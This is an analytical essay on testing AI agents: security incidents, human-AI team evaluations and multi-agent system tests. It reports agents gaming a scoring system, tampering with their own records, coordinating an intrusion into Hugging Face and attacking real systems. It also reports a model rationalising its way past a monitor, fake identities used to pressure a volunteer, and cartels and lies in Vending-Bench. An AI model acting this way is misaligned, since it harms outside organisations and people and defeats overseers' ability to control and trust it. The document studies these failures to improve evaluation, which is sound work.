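OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use it to break in and retrieve a secret code as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sealed-off environment, to see what each could do alone.

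The setup was like an exam that thousands of students sit in separate rooms. But many of the agents could use the same internal store of software packages, and agents noticed traces of other agents there. On July 8, one agent left a message in the store asking for help with a task it could not solve. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board by July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems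 and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they wanted to know how ExploitGym scored their work. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the secret code for any task without breaking in. They did not submit it, because they believed that a second check of their records would disqualify anyone who had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores on the first evening, but they spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

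The agents also behaved differently from students who each want a good mark. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little computing budget left. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero, since it believed it had seen the secret code and would be disqualified. It concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A student who is sure of failing might also help a friend, but the agents did this for hundreds of strangers, some of them copies working on exactly the same task.

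#### Did the assumption of separate runs cause the attack?

OpenAI had a chance to discover that the runs were not separate. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the store, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on July 7. It writes that the leaders handling incidents did not see at the time how significant the messages were.

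People who think of each run as a separate candidate could easily miss that significance. This is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues blame the decision on a comparison with people. Engineers also run ordinary programs in separate environments without thinking of them as students. OpenAI does, however, warn security teams to stop assuming that the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers will constrain an attack.

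The impossible tasks are a strong rival explanation. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these probably have no solution of the intended kind. They make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Most agents seem to have looked for help because they were stuck. Their willingness to break out did not depend on having other agents around. In May, before there was a message board, a single agent that could not open the files it needed tried to get internet access through the software store.

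Training probably also contributed. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later found that, in rare cases, its models had learned during training to communicate through channels nobody had given them, and that training had reinforced this.

OpenAI had also removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, so the agents met far fewer refusals than a customer would. No monitor was reading their reasoning during the test. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its coding product made models less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems.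 The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents would attack outside systems in ordinary use.

These explanations account for the cheating better than for its scale. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. They shared stolen passwords and working methods, and a few agents assigned jobs to the rest. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinator. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. They add that the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

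Anderson pointed out that the agents on the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. Their reasons for attacking were also partly selfish. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. It found that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping the group. So the assumption that runs were separate probably did not cause the cheating, but it left open the connection that allowed hundreds of cheating agents to combine in one attack.

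Some details of this account may be wrong. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to use agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They caught the agents reading the records making errors and could not rule out that those agents had misled them on purpose. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

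### Expecting agents to stop where a professional would

A faulty setup left Anthropic's security tests online, and Claude models in those tests broke into real organizations. Each model worked alone, and its instructions described a simulation but did not specify which systems were off limits.

Anthropic wrote in July that one model, Claude Mythos 5, went to lengths that would probably have shown a human participant that this was no longer just a test. The model needed an account on a public website to publish a malicious software package. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register. When that failed, it found another way to get the account, and 15 real systems installed the package.

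The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | The system belonged to an unrelated real company | Stopped |

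Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

Even the one model that stopped its attack is less reassuring than a professional who did the same. When Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. An employer who sees a security expert refuse to go further learns something about that person's character, but a single refusal by a model may be luck, so testers have to repeat the situation to find out.

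#### How much was the faulty connection to blame?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been misinformed and exercises of this kind train people to look for any route to the target. By September, it had changed its mind and described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

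In one experiment, Anthropic took the record of a run in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real system, edited it to make it clearer that the system was real, and let the model continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed single results from the run, on their own, to other instances of Mythos 5. These instances were much more likely to recognize that the system was real, so the evidence was clear enough for the model to understand, at least when it had no attack to finish.

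In July, Anthropic relied on what Claude said it believed, and later regretted it. People often rely on each other's accounts, and a colleague's explanation of a mistake is usually worth hearing, but a model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence. It can mislead software as well as people. New monitors that read models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation misled them too.

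Still, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. A British test gives some evidence that similar behavior also occurs when internet access is intentional.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in its *Incident Report*. AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose, because a capable human attacker would have it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate access from Anthropic's own misconfiguration. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent).

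Those percentages are rough because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

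The British agents had no instructions to leave strangers alone. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend. AISI was therefore relying on the training, and does not say that it expected the agents to act like professionals. In both cases, though, testers left out an important rule because they expected the agent to follow it anyway.

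In some runs of AISI's test, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. That may have pushed them toward forbidden ones, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. But agents also used forbidden solutions in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain their behavior.

Writing the rules down would help some models more than others. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often, so the missing rule seems to have been a cause of its attacks. Mythos 5 so readily explained away unwelcome evidence that a clearer rule might have helped it less. Still, Anthropic thinks that a prompt listing the permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

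Anthropic's remark about what a person would have noticed is a plausible judgment, but nobody tested it by giving people the same exercise with the same false information. A human contestant who had been assured that everything was simulated might also have attacked a real company, at least for a while.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in which its models acted on real systems during tests. In one, a model sent a false tip to the police. Most people would hesitate to do that even during a test, so a tester could easily fail to forbid it.

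### Calling an AI an employee

Comparing an agent to a person can also affect how well people check its work. In an experiment with over 1,200 managers, those who were told that the AI was an employee found 18 percent fewer errors. It is therefore a mistake to assume that a company can introduce an agent as a new colleague and still get the same quality of review.

An 18 percent drop can matter more than it appears to, because what harms a company is the errors that remain. If managers normally find a share *q* of all errors, and the label reduces that by 18 percent, the number of missed errors is multiplied by:

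(1 − 0.82*q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

Suppose a set of reports contains 100 errors. Managers who would have found 50 now find 41, so they miss 59 instead of 50, an increase of 18 percent. Careful managers who would have found 80 now find about 66, so they miss about 34 instead of 20, an increase of 72 percent. If the percentage drop in errors found is the same for everyone, the label increases missed errors most at companies with good reviewers.

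This case gives better evidence about cause than the security incidents do, because the researchers could change the label. In the July 2026 incidents, missing precautions coincided with impossible tasks, absent safeguards and unusual models, and nobody can repeat the events with only one of these factors changed.

The result does not show why the label matters. Managers may trust an employee to have checked the work already. They may feel that an employee is responsible for its own mistakes, or find it awkward to criticize a colleague. These explanations suggest different remedies. A reminder that the agent has not checked its work would help with misplaced trust, but a manager who feels less responsible may need to sign the report personally.

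Job-based tests with blind grading, such as GDPval, can miss the effect entirely. Blind grading is the right way to compare quality, but a company that then introduces the winning model as "our new analyst" may catch fewer of the model's errors than it expected from the test.

### What holds people back

People who could cheat or break into a computer often don't, because they get tired, fear for their reputation, risk legal action, or have colleagues who object. The incidents are good evidence that agents lack some of these constraints, but the evidence is mixed for others.

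#### Fatigue

The evidence is clearest for fatigue. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, and many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on. Agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

A person given an impossible task would eventually stop. OpenAI says that persistence can amplify bad behavior, though it doesn't compare agents with people on this point. Agents are limited by their computing budget, which the tester chooses. A large budget helps measure a model's full ability, but it also gives a stuck agent more time to look for a workaround.

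#### Reputation

Agents on the message board had something like reputations among themselves. They used names, apologized for false alarms and thanked one another for help. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding digital signatures to their messages. These habits made the group better organized but did not protect Hugging Face.

Outside the group, the agents had little to lose. The agent in AISI's worst case could invent a new identity whenever it needed one, and it would carry no reputation into its next job. People can open false accounts too, but they still have a career under their real name. This difference may have influenced the agents' behavior, but none of the investigations varied what an agent stood to lose, so they cannot show that a lasting reputation would have stopped the agent in AISI's case.

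#### Liability

The companies bore the consequences of these incidents and had to notify the victims, shut down tests and repair systems. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the test environments.

Penalties do have some effect on agents. OpenAI's agents had the secret codes and held them back for days because they expected a check, which did not exist, to disqualify them for using them. But the penalty they feared applied only to their score. They responded by trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. They did not give similar weight to any penalty for attacking another company. Human cheats also hide evidence, but a person considering breaking into a company has to think about prison as well as a failed exam.

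#### Colleagues who object

Many of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent explained why it continued: "task impossible, peers doing it". The laboratory studies of cheating found that seeing others cheat had a similar effect.

Some agents did object. One recognized the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher from an account it had no right to use, to get access to a private dataset. A fellow agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack itself, so its veto prevented one kind of harm while a much larger one continued. The board's veto system was also unreliable. On another occasion, an agent announced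 a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

No agent told a human what was going on. In a search of about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents decided that it was not their job. Others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was no user to tell. They did not look for a way, but OpenAI had not given them an obvious one. An employee who discovers a crime at work usually knows a manager's name and phone number. The lack of reports may therefore be due to the test environment as much as the models. A system-level test could separate these two causes by giving agents a clear way to contact a person.

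Anthropic's agents worked alone, so they had no colleagues to object. In AISI's test, the outside volunteer objected after looking at the code and refused to accept it. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

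## Tests of people and AI working together

Most job-based tests, including JobBench, leave out the person who would use the agent. In an office, someone usually picks the task, answers the agent's questions and catches some of its mistakes. How many they catch can depend on whether their company calls the AI an employee. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the person and the AI together and measure how much more the person achieves with the AI's help.

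### What to measure in a team

Kulveit and colleagues propose 13 measures in three groups:

| Group | What evaluators would measure |
|---|---|
| Team performance | Quality and novelty of the results, time and resources used, stability across conditions |
| Outcomes for the person | Satisfaction, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI, sense of control |
| Quality of collaboration | Effort spent communicating, shared understanding, adaptation to the partner, recovery from mistakes |

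The groups can give conflicting results. Suppose an accountant finishes her month-end report in half the time with an agent, but after six months can no longer find an error in the bank figures without it. Team performance has improved while her own skill has declined. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, warn that because of this kind of decline, working alongside an agent isn't safe in itself. They had a model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong in particular jobs, and loss of workers' skills and oversight made up 21 percent of them. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but the scenarios are imagined, so the figure doesn't measure how often such losses happen.

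As a first test, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source software. Some would work alone and some with an AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also attempt the problems by itself. Evaluators would count the problems solved, check how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and test people's unaided skill before and after.

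Because testing with real participants is slow, one proposal divides testing into three tiers. Developers would screen every model on its own, try out designs with simulated partners, and bring in real participants when a system is close to release or when nobody has yet measured how people and AI perform together in that field.

### The value of a human minute

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) made a similar proposal a year earlier. They call their tests *centaur evaluations*, after the half-human creature of Greek myth, and treat a team the way economists treat a factory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* gives the formula:

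*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the computing budget, for example in tokens, and *L* is human time in minutes. The person alone scores *f*(0, *L*) and the AI alone scores *f*(*K*, 0). Each model has its own function *f*, so two models that score the same alone may gain different amounts from a person's help.

Suppose an accountant scores 60 points on a report after an hour's work without an agent. With one, the scores are:

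| Minutes of her time | Score with the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 60 | 82 |

When she works with the agent for an hour, she scores 22 points more than she would alone and 12 points more than the agent would alone. Her first ten minutes add one point each, but the next fifty add only 0.04 each, so her employer would probably want her to spend ten minutes on this report and move on to another. An extra minute can also lower the score if she spends it overruling correct answers.

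The two proposals differ mainly in their aims. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want human labor to remain economically relevant. Kulveit and colleagues also hope that tests of human-AI teams would encourage developers to build models that ask questions and admit uncertainty, which current benchmarks rarely reward.

### Two imperfect checkers

The safety version of the argument comes from Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. A benchmark called LabSafety Bench had tested how well models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. Its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to use there, partly because none identified more than 70 percent. Radpour objects that this treats the model as the only safeguard, when a laboratory also has people looking for hazards. If either can raise the alarm, a hazard gets through only when both miss it:

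chance that both miss = chance that the AI misses × chance that the person misses what the AI missed

Suppose a person misses 10 percent of hazards and an AI misses 20 percent. If their misses are independent, only 2 percent of hazards (0.1 × 0.2) get past both, so adding the AI cuts missed hazards by four-fifths even though it misses twice as many as the person. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, 10 percent get past both and adding the AI doesn't help. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, about 5.6 percent get past both.

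Radpour's own projections all assume that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. In one, a tired person on a night shift catches half of the hazards, and adding an AI that catches 70 percent cuts the share missed from 50 to 15 percent. Radpour reasons that models do not tire or get used to bad practice, so they should fail at different moments from people. That is plausible, but Radpour reports no experiment that measures how often the two miss the same hazard.

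The AI may also change how the person works, since someone who relies on it may look less carefully. In the example, as long as her misses stay independent of the AI's, she would have to miss more than half of all hazards before the pair did worse than she had done alone (0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent).

A greater danger is that the person in the example trusts the AI when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. If she erred that often on the hazards the AI missed, the two together would miss 11 to 16 percent of all hazards, more than she would miss without the AI. Radpour recognizes this danger and wants benchmarks to measure how often human and AI errors coincide and whether people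 act on warnings. LabSafety Bench's accuracy score doesn't measure either of these.

### Does the team beat the AI?

Hazard checking suits teams of a person and an AI because only one of them has to raise the alarm. In most work, the two have to settle on one answer, and the person can reject a correct suggestion from the AI. So it matters whether evaluators compare the team with the person alone or with whichever of the two does better alone.

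Across 420 papers on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would outscore about 70 percent of people working without AI. But teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In their 2024 analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, the gain was 0.64 and the loss was 0.23.

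Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person helped. The loss may also be slightly exaggerated, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Even so, several of the individual studies below show the same pattern.

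| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Members of the public naming a relevant illness | Better than with AI | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Novices solving biology problems | About 5% | Often better than together | Over 17% |
| Programmers solving tasks chosen to defeat AI | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% |

The doctors' scores come from a 2024 trial of GPT-4 described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The difference between 74 and 76 percent was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two later trials in which AI did improve doctors' work, though the doctors again did not clearly beat the AI alone. One of these trials, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion.

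*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows where a person and a model working together can lose a right answer. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what care to seek. Each person used one of three models from 2024 or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. The models nearly always identified a relevant condition when given the whole scenario. When participants described the scenario to them, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, often because the participant had left out symptoms. These participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one.

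The 94.9 percent score depended on a complete description that doctors had helped write. Patients at home have to supply the description themselves, so they could not get that score. Whether to offer such a model to the public should therefore depend on its score when a person uses it.

The programmers are the exception in the table. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) had 45 students and recent graduates each attempt two tasks alone and two with an AI. They solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the AI. But the study included a type of task only if leading models almost always failed it, so the lead that people working with the AI had over the AI alone was largely a result of how the tasks were selected. The tasks also included tedious work added to slow down unaided programmers. The study shows that people and the models of mid-2025 did better together on some tasks, but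 not how common such tasks are.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of the work, which fits the programmers' success. But they compared separate studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the better results.

#### Testing what an AI adds to a dangerous person

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that testing an AI alone would greatly underestimate the harm someone could do with it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) partly tested this claim in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve, using either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. But the models often scored even higher on their own, so testing them alone would usually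 have overestimated what these people could do with them.

The main exception was a general exam on which novices with AI beat the best model alone, although a few participants had found some of the exam questions online. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and found no improvement in the main outcome, but so few people in either group finished the tasks that this is weak evidence of safety. Kulveit and colleagues' claim looks too strong for novices. An expert who knows which suggestions to ignore might get much more from the same model, so a safety test needs participants with the same skills as the people whose use of the model is a concern.

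### Are these tests worth the trouble?

Tests with people are expensive when the tasks are long. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,600 attempts in each group. If each task takes almost seven hours, like GDPval's, that is more than 10,000 hours of work per group. Having each person work both with and without the AI reduces the number of attempts needed, because it removes some of the effect of differences between people. Short tasks are much cheaper. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

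Tests with people are also slow, which is harder to fix with money. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks in 2024, but the study appeared in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit participants online, and that not every version of a model needs a test with people. This is a good answer for a company choosing when to release a product, but it relies heavily on the simulated partners in the middle tier to test the other versions.

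So far there is little reason to trust those simulated partners. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a scenario did not help predict real people's scores on it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulations probably leave out much of people's bias and fatigue, and would use them only for early screening. But a developer who chose the design that worked best for these simulated patients could easily choose the wrong one for real patients. Newer models may imitate people better, but someone would have to check them against real people before relying on them.

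Another objection is that human-AI teams may stop mattering as AI improves. The usual precedent is chess, where the best players with AI assistance beat both the best people and the best AI from 2005 until around 2014, according to Coey (2026). Luo and colleagues expect models to eventually solve some of their tasks alone.

Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss this objection directly. They come closest when they discuss driverless cars. They agree that these cars need thorough testing alone, but point out that the cars still share the road with human drivers and depend on people who monitor the fleet. That is true, but it doesn't show that a car needs a human partner at the wheel. If an AI can get all the information it needs and reliably does better alone, a test that adds a person measures an arrangement that an employer has little reason to keep, except perhaps to have someone to hold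 responsible.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula is a better reply because it can show when an extra minute of human time no longer improves the result. This works only if evaluators also test the AI alone every time. They should repeat the comparison with new models, since a person who improved the results last year may now make them worse.

All of these proposals include a person on the team, though Kulveit and colleagues' definition also allows for several agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no user who could trust them too much or lose a skill, so most of the 13 measures would not have applied. In Haupt and Brynjolfsson's formula, *L* would be zero, leaving only *f*(*K*, 0), a single score for the agents' output. That score could be the same whether the agents had solved the tasks or broken into another company to find out how to cheat.

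## Tests of whole systems of agents

A system-level test examines the whole system, including the agents, the tools and files they share, and the people who supervise them. Testing the OpenAI agents one at a time would not have shown how they could combine to attack Hugging Face.

Researchers at the Gradient Institute in Australia have written two guides that cover such tests, both with government support. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that one organization controls. Its sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for Australia's industry department, also covers systems in which agents from several organizations interact.

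### Building a contained copy

The tester first has to decide what belongs to the system. In the 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues include the environment, every agent, the message channels and shared databases, and controls such as access limits and monitors. The environment is an isolated simulation, perhaps with a fake bank and a mail server that doesn't deliver mail. The agents should run exactly as the company will deploy them, because rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent.

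In one of their examples, a manufacturer uses four agents to forecast demand, buy materials, plan production and book transport. The forecasting agent misreads a single number, so the others order far too much of everything. To test this system, they suggest planting that error in a sandbox and adding up what it costs in materials, overtime and freight. The other three agents might do well in separate tests, since each would be filling the order it received.

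They would also show the faulty plans to a human supply-chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the misread number. The sequel suggests also testing the people who approve the agents' actions, by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch under a normal workload.

Testing a system of agents for a single round is rarely enough, because an agent's behavior depends on earlier messages and files. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents share a goal and a group chat and each have their own computer. Reid and colleagues recount how OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts there in 2025. When o3 asked a Claude agent to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents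 took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A test that stopped after o3's first message would have recorded the fabrication but missed its effect on the other agents.

Testers also have to repeat the whole simulation, since the same starting point can lead to different results. Agents in one run influence one another, so 30 runs with 100 agents each provide 30 independent observations of the group, not 3,000. If *n* runs produce no serious failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, comes from:

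(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent. Getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300.

What the tester measures matters as much as the number of runs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy benchmark in which checking only the final outputs missed 41.7 percent of violations, because agents had also leaked data in places such as their messages to one another. Reading the messages isn't enough either. In a benchmark of secret collusion, an AI judge could not reliably detect the collusion, so the testers also had to measure how far the group's results fell short of the best possible ones.

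### What developers test now

Li and colleagues' survey covers 40 safety benchmarks for agents published up to March 2026. Nine deal mainly with groups of agents, more than for any other type of risk in the survey, but these nine are too alike. All use simplified sandboxes and give agents a fixed set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a group that refused to do anything could get a perfect score. None tests how errors spread between agents in the systems that companies use.

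One of the nine, SafeAgents, tests both single agents and groups on tasks from existing safety benchmarks. On a set of risky programming tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5 percent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 percent of the time against a group with a central coordinator. Because the tasks were the same, these results are much better evidence about groups than a comparison of two unrelated benchmarks.

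Companies publish few of their own tests of agent groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes two, which are group versions of BrowseComp (searching the web for obscure information) and ProgramBench (programming). Both appear in the chapter on capabilities, while the chapters on agentic safety and alignment have no section on groups.

In August 2026, Anderson counted these and Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing businesses, as the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards. He seems to have missed at least one. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an earlier search test in which Opus coordinated other Claude models. His count also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't show how rare these tests are now.

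Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a safety test than the two tests in the Opus 5 card. In it, Claude formed cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. If Anthropic had looked only at profits, some of this behavior could have seemed like good performance.

Companies may see little need for group tests because few connect agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry and found that deliberate coordination was rare outside programming, where an agent may hand parts of a job to others. But they point out that employees' separate agents can work on the same document, calendar or codebase. A company could therefore be running a group of agents without having decided to build one.

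### One task, nine setups

The following test and its results are invented for illustration. An accounting firm wants agents to check 1,000 invoices and correct its ledger. The tester copies the firm's files, plants 100 errors in the copies and forbids the agents to make payments without approval.

Every setup has a budget of 10 million tokens, split equally among its copies: a single copy gets all of it, ten copies get 1 million each, and 100 copies get 100,000 each. In the groups, a program divides the invoices equally among the copies. Isolated copies each correct their own version of the ledger, and the program merges the results. Connected copies share one ledger and a message board. Each group runs on either one model or an equal mix of five. There are nine setups, including the single copy (1 + 2 × 2 × 2).

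| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| One copy and ten isolated copies of the same model | Dividing the work and the budget |
| Isolated and connected copies, in groups of the same size and models | Contact between agents |
| One model and five models, all isolated | Whether different models make different mistakes |
| One model and five models, all connected | The same, plus how the models influence one another |
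| Ten copies and 100 copies | A larger group with less budget per agent |

The last comparison changes two things at once, so the tester should also try 100 copies with 1 million tokens each. The five models need to perform about equally well alone, or the mixed group may do better only because it contains a stronger model. If connected copies behave worse, the tester can remove the message board but keep the shared ledger to see whether the messages were responsible.

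Other settings should stay the same throughout. They did not in Anthropic's search for security flaws, where the coordinated agents also had more tokens and more code to search. The amount of reasoning also matters, and more is not always better. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at its "high" effort setting, not at "max".

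Suppose the firm's tester runs each setup 100 times and gets these results for ten copies:

| Setup | Errors corrected, on average | Runs with an unapproved payment |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, one model | 82 | 5 |
| Isolated, five models | 82 | 4 |
| Connected, one model | 90 | 15 |
| Connected, five models | 88 | 8 |

Judged by the average number of corrections, the firm should connect ten copies of one model. But that setup also makes unapproved payments in three times as many runs as the isolated copies do. Contact adds 10 bad runs with one model and 4 with five models, so mixing models seems to prevent 6:

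(15 − 5) − (8 − 4) = 6

Contact probably does some harm, since the 95 percent margin of error on that effect is about 8 percentage points. The benefit of mixing is smaller than its margin of about 10.5 points. The tester would need more than 300 runs per setup for a 6-point difference to exceed its margin.

The firm should also look at how bad the worst runs were, because 15 runs with one small payment each are very different from 15 runs that emptied the account. It would need to know how often several agents made the same mistake, whether another agent or a person caught it, and how long the work took. Measuring how the agents worked together would also help. In its game-building experiment, for example, Anthropic tracked the share of each agent's files that other agents had written.

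#### The cost of testing every combination

Such a test is expensive. Willison's estimate of the Navier–Stokes proof's cost at public prices implies about $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that price each run costs $500, so 100 runs of each of the nine setups would cost $450,000, and 300 runs of each would cost $1.35 million. An AI company could afford the larger amount, but most accounting firms could not.

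Deliberately causing a rare failure takes far fewer runs than waiting for one. The tester could have one agent make an unapproved payment and see whether the others object, ignore it or start doing the same. This might take only a few dozen runs. The test would show whether the group limits the problem or makes it worse, but not how often an agent would make the first payment on its own.

The number of possible setups is harder to deal with. A system with ten features that can each be on or off has 1,024 combinations. Testing the planned system and then changing one feature at a time takes only 11 setups, but can miss effects that depend on two features together. In the example, mixing models made little difference to isolated agents but possibly a large difference to connected agents. A sensible compromise is to change features one at a time and test pairs only when there is reason to expect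 an interaction, as with shared files and message boards.

### Does the copy behave like the real system?

A sandbox may leave out the conditions that cause unsafe behavior. Li and colleagues' survey found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently reported more unsafe behavior than simpler benchmarks of similar risks. The benchmarks also differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that results from simple sandboxes are often too favorable.

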